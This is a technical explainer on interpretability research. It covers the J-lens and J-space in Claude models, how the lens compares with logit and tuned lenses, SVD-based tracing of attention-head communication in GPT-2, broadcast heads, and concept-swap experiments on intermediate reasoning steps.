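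The *J-space component* of an activation is the nearest point in this set. For $(3, 2, 1)$ it is $(3, 2, 0)$, which leaves a remainder of $(0, 0, 1)$. No single projection matrix extracts the component, because the relevant cone differs between activations. Checking every cone is infeasible, since there are nearly $10^{100}$ of them with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and $k = 25$. Gurnee and colleagues therefore use an approximate search called gradient pursuit, which repeatedly adds the vector that best matches the unexplained part of the activation and then readjusts the weights.

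This procedure uses J-lens vectors as building blocks for activations, although they are defined as reading vectors, by a derivative. Reading and writing vectors transform differently under a change of coordinates, so an activation may lie in the J-space in one coordinate system and outside it in another. Whether J-lens vectors also work for writing has to be tested by experiment, and most of the evidence comes from swapping one J-lens vector for another.

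To choose $k$, Gurnee and colleagues counted how many J-lens vectors improve the reconstruction of an activation by more than random directions would. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they study most, this count was close to zero in the first third of the layers and later levelled off at a median of about 25. With $k$ set to that value, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explained.

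Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also indicate that most of what the residual stream holds lies outside the J-space. Some SAE features have directions that score sharply on a few tokens, while others score diffusely across the vocabulary. Excluding features that merely promote the next token, the share that scored sharply peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. The features with diffuse scores mostly tracked bookkeeping details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

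### The layer band and its capacity

Gurnee and colleagues place the useful band of layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers, the readouts look like noise, the top word does not persist from one position to the next, and the J-lens vectors collapse into a small subspace. In later layers, the top word is usually the token the model is about to produce. Within the band, the readouts often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, when the model was counting to five, they included "halfway" and "done".

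All of these measurements rely on the J-lens, so its failure to find anything in early layers could be a fault of the lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test without it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input vector for a country name with a mixture of two countries' vectors, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. They then measured where each layer's activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed vectors. As $\alpha$ rose, the activation moved smoothly along this line in early layers. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to one country's activation and then jumped to the other's.

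Something does change at that depth, regardless of what the lens can read there, but the change is not specific to the J-space. The J-space component became decisive slightly earlier, and by the middle of the band the rest of the activation was also decisive. The edges of the band may also vary between models. When Nanda and two collaborators compared layers in Qwen 3.6 27B, the middle region looked like two or three overlapping bands instead of one clean block.

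Gurnee and colleagues measured how much the J-space holds at once by having Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a list word as present if the lens ranked it in the top 25 at any layer of the band. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present, and this number stayed flat as the list grew. At a single layer, only one or two were present.

When the list came from a single category, by contrast, the readout included words the model hadn't read yet. After "shark" alone, it already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean", and within a few items it contained nearly all 80 words of the category. That count depends on pooling across layers, since one layer's top 25 can't hold 80 words. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals dropped out within a few words. The model was probably representing the category, which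 the lens showed as its members, so the 25 active vectors are not 25 separate ideas.

Capacity also depended on the task. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence while keeping two things in mind. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token almost as often as expected by chance (46% against 53%), but a concept and the answer to a sum rarely did (9%, against 29% expected by chance). The answer reached the top five somewhere in the response on 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only extra task.

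### Why a mean derivative might beat a regression

A simpler way to connect a middle layer to the final one would be to record both on many texts and fit a linear regression. Nanda argues that this measures something different from the derivative. If an activation contains "basketball", a regression predicts what the final layer will probably contain, including related concepts that later layers have yet to compute. The derivative measures which outputs would become more likely if the activation contained very slightly more "basketball". Such a small change does not trigger the later computations, so the readout stays closer to what the activation already contains.

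Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, published in August, showed when this difference disappears. Suppose the activation $h$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the final state is a smooth function $f(h)$ that does not grow too fast. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

and the right-hand side is exactly the slope of the least-squares regression. The proof integrates by parts. For any smooth density $p$,

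$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[f_i(h)\,\frac{\partial \log p(h)}{\partial h_j}\right],$$

and for a Gaussian the gradient of $\log p$ is $-\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gives the result, a version of what statisticians call Stein's lemma.

For other distributions, let $r(h)$ be the gradient of $\log p$ minus the Gaussian expression. The regression slope then equals the mean derivative plus $\mathbb{E}[\tilde f(h)\,r(h)^\top]$, where $\tilde f$ is $f$ minus its mean. A separate error comes from curvature, because no linear map can reproduce a nonlinear function. Yan and colleagues estimated both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they were smaller in layers closer to the output, which would help explain why the J-lens does badly in early layers.

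A one-dimensional example shows how much the regression slope and the mean derivative can differ. Suppose later layers compute $y = \tanh(5h)$, which is steep near $h = 0$ and almost flat at $h = \pm 1$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the regression slope and the mean derivative are both 0.79. If $h$ is always either $1$ or $-1$, the regression slope is 1.00 and the mean derivative is 0.001. Yan and colleagues treat such a gap as the J-lens's bias. By Nanda's argument, it is the J-lens's benefit if the steep step is a later computation, such as getting from France to Paris. But if later layers only read a concept through a threshold, the J-lens could miss that concept.

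The theorem also assumes that the final state depends only on $h$, but in a transformer it also depends on activations at other positions. Suppose the final score copies a quantity $c$ from an earlier position, and the current activation $h$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $c$ but no effect on the score. If both are Gaussian with variance 1, regressing the score on $h$ gives a slope of 0.8 because of the correlation, while the derivative is zero because $h$ has no influence. The two methods can therefore disagree even when the activations are Gaussian.

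The *template lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues built for words of more than one token, provides some evidence that the difference matters in practice. For each word $w$, they averaged activations from passages that stop just before it, subtracted the overall mean and multiplied by the inverse covariance. Stein's lemma suggests that this should approximate the J-lens, but the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. The comparison is imperfect because the templates come only from places where the word is about to appear.

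Ordinary activations lie near a curved surface, and *How to track your tangent space* (2026) splits each Jacobian into a part along that surface and a part pointing away from it. Much of the J-lens's explanatory power came from the part pointing away. In late layers the along-surface parts largely cancelled in the average, particularly in Qwen and Llama models. The J-lens therefore partly describes how a model responds to activations that ordinary text doesn't produce. A regression has little data about directions in which activations hardly vary, so the two methods can differ here too.

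The choice of target positions may matter as much as that of derivatives. After "Michael Jordan", a model may retrieve "basketball" long before using it, and a lens that counts effects on later tokens can detect this. According to Nanda, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests, so later positions account for most of the J-lens's gain over the logit lens.

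Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of source and target positions to see which positions contribute. They found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour, while others involved a few positions with unusually wide influence. They then rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from selected pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept ranked in the top ten.

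| Position pairs used | Average count over six tasks |
| --- | --- |
| All | 18.71 |
| Largest 50% | 18.60 |
| Largest 20% | 22.14 |
| Largest 10% | 22.00 |
| Largest 1% | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 |

Keeping the largest 20% raised the count by 18% but did not help on multi-step factual questions. The same-position lens retained 91% of the full lens's count, which fits poorly with the view that later positions contribute most. The two results are not directly comparable because Yan and colleagues used a different model and metric and did not include the logit lens. They describe their work as in progress.

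### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on six kinds of prompt, including factual questions with an intermediate step, arithmetic, planned rhymes and misspelt words. Each prompt requires Sonnet 4.5 to compute a known single-token concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. A lens succeeded if the concept appeared among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and the overall score combined many values of $k$.

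The J-lens scored highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and word associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token is a full stop or a line break. One prompt led to the answer "red" by way of the planet Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments until 58% of depth, then "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of depth onwards.

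The scoring helps a lens whose top words change from layer to layer, because every layer is another chance to name the concept. That may have put the tuned lens at a disadvantage, but it is less likely to explain the gap between the logit lens and the J-lens. The J-lens also did better in interventions. On the multi-step questions, deleting its direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as deleting the other lenses' directions, and swaps along its vectors succeeded more often.

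The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they want to see intermediate steps rather than the output.

Independent researchers have replicated some of the results. Nanda and his collaborators fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts and reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspellings. They also count the result on associations as a success, although its scores were low. They did not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of errors in their own experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model.

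A self-described beginner got a much less favourable result for the J-lens when comparing it with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium, old models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next-token prediction on 60 held-out prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, and the remaining layer was almost a tie.

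This metric tests next-token prediction, on which the J-lens also came last in Anthropic's own comparison on Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-2 test did not examine intermediate concepts, so it provides little evidence about them. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. In a second measurement, the J-lens was worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. This result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens's definition counts effects on later tokens.

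Too little data is probably not the main explanation, since fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 left the result essentially unchanged. The treatment of unusually large activations made more difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though it still did worse than the logit lens everywhere. Another blogger found that a few directions with outsized effects dominated the Jacobian in GPT-2 medium. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix reduced their influence and improved agreement with the model's next token at every layer tested. At layer 12, the corrected lens did slightly better than the logit lens. Researchers who fit a J-lens to a small model should check for this problem before trusting the readouts.

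### What a readout can miss

The vocabulary limits what any of these lenses can name. "Blackmail" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's readouts only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". On 126 multi-step questions, the J-lens succeeded much less often as the name of the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But it needs a list of words in advance and a few hundred forward passes for each word. Gurnee and colleagues also trained an auxiliary model to propose whole phrases, which took much more compute.

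Even a complete list of concepts would not show how they fit together. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight", for example, does not show whether the model has linked the number to the spider. At some positions, the top words make no sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these cases reflect noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content that people fail to recognise, and have not measured how common they are. Nanda expects many false positives, which matters when auditors search readouts for signs of hidden motives.

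Some tokens also rank highly for reasons unrelated to the activation. In GPT-2, the final step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and the beginner's test found a correlation of 0.66 between that amount and the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing this amount worsened the correct token's typical rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens. A lens can therefore look accurate by favouring commas and other common tokens. Nanda points to a related problem: tokens with long vectors have more variable scores, so they reach the top of the list more often. He suspects this might contribute to the English words that appear in readouts of Chinese prompts.

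The lack of clear readouts from early layers remains unexplained. These layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form that an average derivative cannot detect. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight open models, gives some support to the second possibility. It reports cleaner early-layer readouts from its R-lens, which runs the model unchanged but treats certain nonlinear factors as constants when computing derivatives. If this holds, the lack of clear readouts is at least partly due to the method.

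The readout can also miss information within the useful band. When Sonnet 4.5 continued passages with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at roughly the right column, which requires some record of their length. But number words were almost entirely absent from the readouts across 11 passages. They appeared when the researchers asked how long the line was, and more often when the model had to give the first letter of that number.

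## Evidence from the weights that components use the same directions

A J-lens vector combines the effects of all later layers, so it does not identify which components read the direction. Researchers can look for those components in the weights, which stay the same for every input. The virtual weight between two components (the earlier one's output matrix multiplied by the later one's input matrix) gives their direct connection. Virtual weights between whole attention heads are hard to interpret because a head can write in dozens of independent directions, and a later head may read only one or two of them. Splitting each head into single directions makes the connection easier to find.

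### Splitting a head into single directions

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a head of width $r$, the matrix that determines what the head copies becomes

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $u_i$. The singular values $s_i$ are non-negative and ordered from largest to smallest. Each piece takes the source token's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by $s_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$.

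The same decomposition applies to the score that decides where a head attends. With a different set of $s_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$, the score between an attending token $t$ and a source token $s$ is

$$h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_s = \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i\,(u_i^\top h_t)(v_i^\top h_s).$$

Here both vectors read from the residual stream. A term is large when the attending token has a large projection onto $u_i$ and the source token has a large projection of the same sign onto $v_i$.

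To measure whether one head's output reaches another's input, Elhage and colleagues had proposed a *composition score*. For an earlier matrix $A$ and a later matrix $B$ it is

$$\frac{\lVert BA\rVert_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. $B$ is the later head's output-value matrix if the question is what that head copies, and its query-key matrix (transposed, for writing at the attending token) if the question is where it attends. If $A$ is a single piece $s_i u_i v_i^\top$, most of the expression cancels and leaves $\lVert B u_i\rVert / \lVert B\rVert_F$, which is how strongly the later head responds to that one writing direction. In GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions and whose heads have width 64, a random direction scores about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036.

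The squared score of a whole head is the average of its pieces' squared scores, weighted by $s_i^2$, so it can hide a strong connection in one piece. If one piece scores 0.3, the other 63 score 0.036 each, and all singular values are equal, the whole head scores only 0.052.

### The inhibition signal in GPT-2

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applied this decomposition to GPT-2 small. It examined heads whose roles Wang and colleagues had identified in 2022 using sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A *duplicate-token head* in layer 3 provides information about which tokens are repeats to four *inhibition heads* in layers 7 and 8. The inhibition heads write a signal that makes a *mover head* in layer 9 attend less to the repeated name. The mover head copies one of the names to the output.

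Scores for whole heads were too noisy to be useful, since heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. After decomposition, single pieces stood out. In one inhibition head, one of the 64 pieces scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to the mover head. The duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two pieces. But no piece stood out in the one case of key composition examined, the link between a head that attends to the previous token and an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Known connections therefore don't always appear as one or two strong directions.

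High scores are only predictions, so Merullo and colleagues tested them by editing the weights. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the highest-scoring piece of a single inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, though for one of the four heads it had little effect. They also tried keeping only one piece in each inhibition head. The difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring pieces, and to 0.04 when they kept the pieces with the largest singular values. The direction in which a head writes most strongly can therefore be nearly irrelevant to a particular later head.

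They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of the vector $u_i$. Multiples of one sign made the mover head avoid the first name, and multiples of the opposite sign made it avoid the second, whichever name was repeated. The signal therefore encodes a position in the sentence rather than a name. Scaling pieces of unrelated heads did not have this effect. When they copied the signal between sentences that differed only in name order, the model's preference for the correct name fell by 97.5% on average, but its answer flipped in only 35% of cases. A vector optimised for the purpose flipped the answer in 45% of cases. The channel looks like a main route for this decision, though probably not the only one.

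### Three dimensions for indexing a list

The inhibition heads are also active in ordinary text, particularly in comma-separated lists, where they attend to earlier items. Merullo and colleagues built a task around this behavior in which each prompt lists 3 to 20 objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing object. GPT-2's accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the model tended to choose the last item whether or not it was correct.

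With more than two objects, scaling one inhibition direction could direct the mover head only to the first or last item. The researchers therefore used three directions, one from each of three inhibition heads, and ran the whole dataset at all 9,261 combinations of strengths from −100 to 100 in steps of 10. The combinations fell into regions, each of which sent the mover head to a particular position in the list. The first and last objects each had a region, and each additional object had a wedge-shaped region between them. At about nine or ten objects, the wedges became thin and started to break up.

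Next, they set the three strengths to values from the region that matched the correct answer's position. Accuracy on lists of three rose from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved on lists of four. The edit requires knowing the right answer's position, so it is not a practical way to improve the model, but it shows that the mover head can use coordinates that earlier heads often fail to supply.

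Merullo and colleagues attribute the model's recall errors partly to crowding, with many items sharing a small space. The break-up of the wedges and the smaller benefit of the edit on long lists both fit this explanation. But the unmodified model already got more than a third of three-item lists wrong, even though the regions were large and clearly separated. On short lists, at least, the model seems to fail because it sets the wrong coordinates, as Merullo and colleagues also suggest. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse as lists grew, though more slowly. The experiments do not establish whether these models use the same mechanism.

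### Using weights to find connections nobody knew about

Starting from one inhibition piece, Merullo and colleagues used the decomposed scores to find much of the known circuit without running the model. They then searched for other heads that write where the mover head reads. The highest-scoring was a head in layer 8 that earlier studies had not linked to the mover head. In prompts such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", this head gave the noun about 35% of its attention if the noun suited the verb and about 5% if it did not. The connection was worth investigating, but its effect was small despite the high score. Adding a large multiple of the layer 8 head's writing direction to the stream raised the mover head's attention to the expected token only from 9% to 12% on average, and did so inconsistently.

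The search can also start from activations rather than weights. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) first located subspaces by intervening on activations, then multiplied those subspaces by each head's query and value matrices. The heads that responded most strongly were in later layers, consistent with the interventions. Starting with interventions avoids having to guess from the weights alone which of many overlaps matter.

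Rotary position embedding, which most recent models use, was one obstacle for the original method. It rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so a head no longer has one obvious query-key matrix to decompose. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions about the rank of the matrices, one can always construct a query-key matrix that gives the correct attention.

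### Why a head attends to one token and not another

Merullo and colleagues relied on years of research into GPT-2 small to choose which heads to examine. A method that starts from a single prompt can work without that knowledge. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) reported that, in GPT-2, a few terms of the SVD usually account for an attention score. Franco and Crovella (2025) turned this into a general procedure in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that removing what those components wrote to that subspace would have prevented the attention.

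The softmax that turns scores into attention is nonlinear, which makes it hard to divide credit among terms. As they explain in a poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella replace it with *relative attention*, the score of the chosen token minus the average score of the others. If $\bar h$ is the average vector of the other available tokens, the relative attention from $t$ to $s$ is

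$$c_{ts} = \sum_k s_k\,(u_k^\top h_t)\; v_k^\top (h_s - \bar h).$$

This is always positive when the softmax gives $s$ more than an equal share of attention, because the exponential of its score then exceeds the average exponential, which is at least the exponential of the average score. It can also be positive when $s$ gets less than an equal share. With scores of 1, 3 and −3, for example, the first token's score is 1 above the average of the others, but the token gets only 12% of the attention.

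The next step is to find the fewest terms that add up to the total. If the terms are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and −1.5, the total is 8 and the first two are enough. The directions in those terms form the subspace. (In this example the procedure leaves out the −1.5, so it finds what attracted the head and can miss what pushed against it.)

Franco and Crovella trace which components wrote the signal by using the fact that the stream is a sum of component outputs. If $o_c$ is what component $c$ added at the attending token, then $u_k^\top h_t = \sum_c u_k^\top o_c$, so each component has a share of every term. The same works for the source token. They again keep the smallest set of components whose shares add up to the total, and can then repeat the procedure for each attention head in that set. This produces a circuit for one prompt from a single forward pass, without comparison prompts or a sparse autoencoder.

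The subspaces were consistently small, but partly because the search was for the smallest ones, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the size. Removing the signals changed performance on the task even though the edited activations still had a very high cosine similarity to the originals. The circuits performed about as well as those that other researchers first reported for the same tasks. Franco and Crovella also found signals that control *attention sinks*, the uninformative tokens (often the first in the text) on which many heads place most of their attention. They traced this control to signals in the token that receives the attention in GPT-2, and to signals in the token that attends in Gemma-2 2B.

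*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a later version of the method that drops the linear substitute and ranks every combination of an earlier component and a singular vector by its effect on the true attention weight. The resulting circuits are much smaller and still have a causal effect on attention, which suggests that the original circuits were larger than necessary.

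All these methods depend on the choice of coordinates, as does the cosine between a probe and a steering vector. If we ignore normalisation, rescaling the residual stream's coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would leave every attention score unchanged, but the SVD would split each score into different terms. Singular vectors are therefore useful candidates for the directions a model computes with, but confirming one requires an intervention.

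### Do many components favour J-lens vectors?

The studies above find links between particular heads. The broader claim about the J-space is that components throughout the model respond more strongly to J-lens vectors than to other directions. Gurnee and colleagues tested MLP blocks and attention heads separately.

The *gain* of a direction is the length of the next MLP block's output when its only input is a unit vector in that direction, divided by the median output length for random directions. The gain of J-lens vectors was about 1 in early layers, rose to roughly 10 within the useful band, and fell again near the output. The directions in which single MLP neurons write had a gain of about 1 in all layers.

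Sparse autoencoder features showed a similar pattern. The features whose J-lens scores were concentrated on the fewest tokens had the highest gain, while the half with the most diffuse scores had a gain near 1. In the early part of the band, the top 1% of features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the J-lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

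Counting the neurons that favor concentrated directions gives better evidence of sharing than measuring the gain, because a few very responsive neurons could produce a large output. For this count, feature directions were sorted into six equal-sized groups by how concentrated their J-lens scores were, and each neuron was assigned to the group containing the direction that best matched its input weights. By chance, each group would get a sixth of the neurons, but the most concentrated group got up to 42% and the most diffuse got 6%. Output weights showed the same ordering, but the preference for concentrated directions peaked late in the band instead of early.

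Some of the high gain may follow from how the J-lens is built. The lens is a derivative through the later layers, so its vectors tend to point in directions to which those layers are sensitive, unlike random vectors. For example, suppose later layers multiply the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream by 10 and leave the second unchanged. A token with output direction $(1, 1)$ then has the J-lens vector $(10, 1)$, which lies almost along the amplified axis. A stricter control would multiply random vectors, instead of the token vectors, by the same average Jacobian and measure their gain. However, the construction cannot fully explain the high gain, because it produces vectors with a gain of only about 1 in early layers.

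A more basic limitation is that the test presents each vector alone, whereas in real text the vector is only a small part of the activation. Some neurons output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If a vector alone gives such a neuron an input of 2, the neuron outputs 2, but if the rest of the activation contributes −5, the neuron outputs zero with or without the vector. A vector that contributes −2 appears to do nothing when tested alone, yet it lowers the output from 5 to 3 when the rest of the activation contributes 5. Gain measured in isolation can therefore overstate or understate a vector's effect in context. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that gain may depend on context and call it a first approximation.

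### Heads that copy J-lens vectors

An attention head can pass a concept to later tokens only if its output-value matrix preserves the concept. Gurnee and colleagues scored every head in the band on gain, defined much as for MLP blocks. They also scored whether the head's output for a J-lens vector resembled that vector more than it resembled the others, correcting for heads that copy everything. They ranked the heads on each score, gave each head the worse of its two ranks, and called the best 1% *broadcast heads*.

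This search returns a top 1% of heads for any set of vectors, so they repeated it with several other sets, including the writing directions of MLP neurons and a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. The rotation keeps all the angles between the vectors but breaks their relation to the weights. The heads selected for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both criteria than those selected for the other sets. Most were in the first half of the band, where the J-lens vectors span fewer dimensions and one head can carry a larger share of those dimensions.

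Gurnee and colleagues then set the output of these heads to zero and compared the results with those from removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. In one test, the *injected-concept* experiment, they added a concept's vector to the activations at the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
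| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stay in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads intact) | 0.09 | no decrease |

They conclude that the heads act on the contents of the J-space and not directly on the output. The first two rows support this less clearly than they seem to. Removing broadcast heads caused about 2.4 times as much loss of readout tokens as removing random heads, and 2.5 times as many changed predictions, so both effects grew in proportion. The random heads matched the broadcast heads only in number and layer, so it is also unclear how much of the difference arises because broadcast heads write more strongly in general.

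The injected-concept result is much stronger. The researchers used only the weights to choose heads that copy J-lens vectors. Removing these heads nearly eliminated reports of a concept that had to travel from the user's message to the answer, while removing random heads did not. The weights alone show only that the heads can copy these vectors. Whether a head does so in a given text depends on where it attends, which its output-value matrix does not determine.

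### The comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues liken this amplification and copying to the *global workspace*, a neuroscience theory in which many specialised brain processes work separately and share selected information through a common hub of limited capacity. They do not claim that the model has the whole architecture. They found no clearly separate specialised modules, and information passes forward through the layers once per token, whereas the brain's workspace relies on recurrent loops. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, welcome the parallels, including the broad connectivity of J-lens vectors, but have reservations. In their version of the theory, information enters the workspace abruptly and in competition with other information. They think this has not yet been fully demonstrated in the model, although the later experiment with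 mixtures of two countries provided some evidence of it. They also thought a capacity of 25 concepts was high compared with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, until further analysis suggested that the 25 vectors express far fewer separate ideas. They add that the J-space has no dedicated units, since the same neurons also carry other information, and that the model has little activity that sustains itself without new input.

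## Swapping one concept for another

The weights show which components can read a J-lens vector. A readout alone can't show whether later layers use that vector on a particular text, so researchers edit the activation and see how the answer changes. For example, the lens might show "spider" while a model works out how many legs an animal has. If later layers use the "spider" vector, replacing it with the "ant" vector should change the answer from 8 to 6, not to 7 or nonsense.

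Such a specific prediction matters because changing an answer in *some* way is easy. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, steered three open models along the J-lens vector for the word that topped the readout in the most layers, and recorded the smallest push that changed the answer. On factual questions from PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers changed at an average push of 13% of the activation's length, and its wrong answers at 4%. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that later layers were using the edited concept, but a change to the specific answer the researcher predicted is much better evidence, because general damage would rarely produce it.

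### How a coordinate swap works

Let $v_s$ be the J-lens vector of the source concept, which the researcher wants to take out, and $v_t$ that of the target concept. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. The first step is to find how much of each vector the activation $h$ contains:

$$c = V^{+}h,$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. This gives the two numbers for which $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ comes closest to $h$. The second step exchanges them:

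$$h' = h + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big) = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

Take $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (2.6, 0.8, 5)$. The first two entries of $h$ match those of $2v_s + v_t$, so $c = (2, 1)$. Swapping the two amounts gives $(1, 2)$, and the new activation is $(2.2, 1.6, 5)$. The third entry is still 5 because the swap doesn't change anything perpendicular to both vectors. A researcher can also double the edit, which here changes the amounts from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 3)$.

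A cruder edit, the *transfer*, skips the pseudoinverse. It takes the reading along $v_s$, which is 2.6 here because $v_t$ overlaps with $v_s$, then subtracts $2.6\,v_s$ and adds $2.6\,v_t$. The result is $(1.56, 2.88, 5)$, which contains $-0.6$ of the source and $3.6$ of the target. The transfer moves the activation 2.6 times as far as the exchange does. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, point out that some published "swaps" use the exchange and others the transfer, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

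They also show that, for vectors of equal length, the exchange is a reflection. It keeps the sum of the source and target amounts but reverses their difference, so an activation that already contains more target than source is pushed away from the target. For example, source and target amounts of $(1, 2)$ become $(2, 1)$.

Swapping twice therefore restores the original. Applying the formula to $(2.2, 1.6, 5)$ gives back $(2.6, 0.8, 5)$. This is a problem when editing several layers in a row, because the residual stream carries the first edit forward and a second swap at the next layer can largely undo it. One remedy is to compute the swapped amounts from an unedited run and hold the activation at those values. The original study describes many of its swaps as "clamped", which probably means something like this.

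### Redirecting an intermediate step

That study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts with a simple case in which the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model answered "Soccer", but when they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every token position, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this over fourteen categories, always with a target outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap brought the target into the top five on 88% of trials. This result is reassuring but not very surprising, given how J-lens vectors are defined.

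The more important swaps edit one word to change a different word in the answer. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer to 6.

Another example concerns planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model ended its couplet with "the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda takes this as a sign that the model computes which word would lead naturally into the planned one.

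Nanda found a prompt about repeated choices particularly persuasive. It listed earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. At the final full stop, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the versions reversed the model's choice in both directions. Nanda sees no good reason for a full stop to encode "switch" unless the model is storing a decision there for later. The researchers also asked the model, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". Replacing the *English* words "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

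These are selected examples. For a systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 two-hop prompts, which, like the spider question, require an unstated intermediate fact. They chose each target at random from the same category as the true intermediate, and counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the target became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded on 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

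There is a less interesting way to get such results. Perhaps the vector for "Paris" is just the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" vector $k$, and "Beijing" is "China" plus the same $k$. Then

$$v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}} = v_{\text{Beijing}} - v_{\text{Paris}},$$

and swapping the countries pushes the activation along the same line as swapping the capitals. The model might never look up the capital of China at all. Even without such a neat relation, the vector for "spider" might simply overlap with the one for "8".

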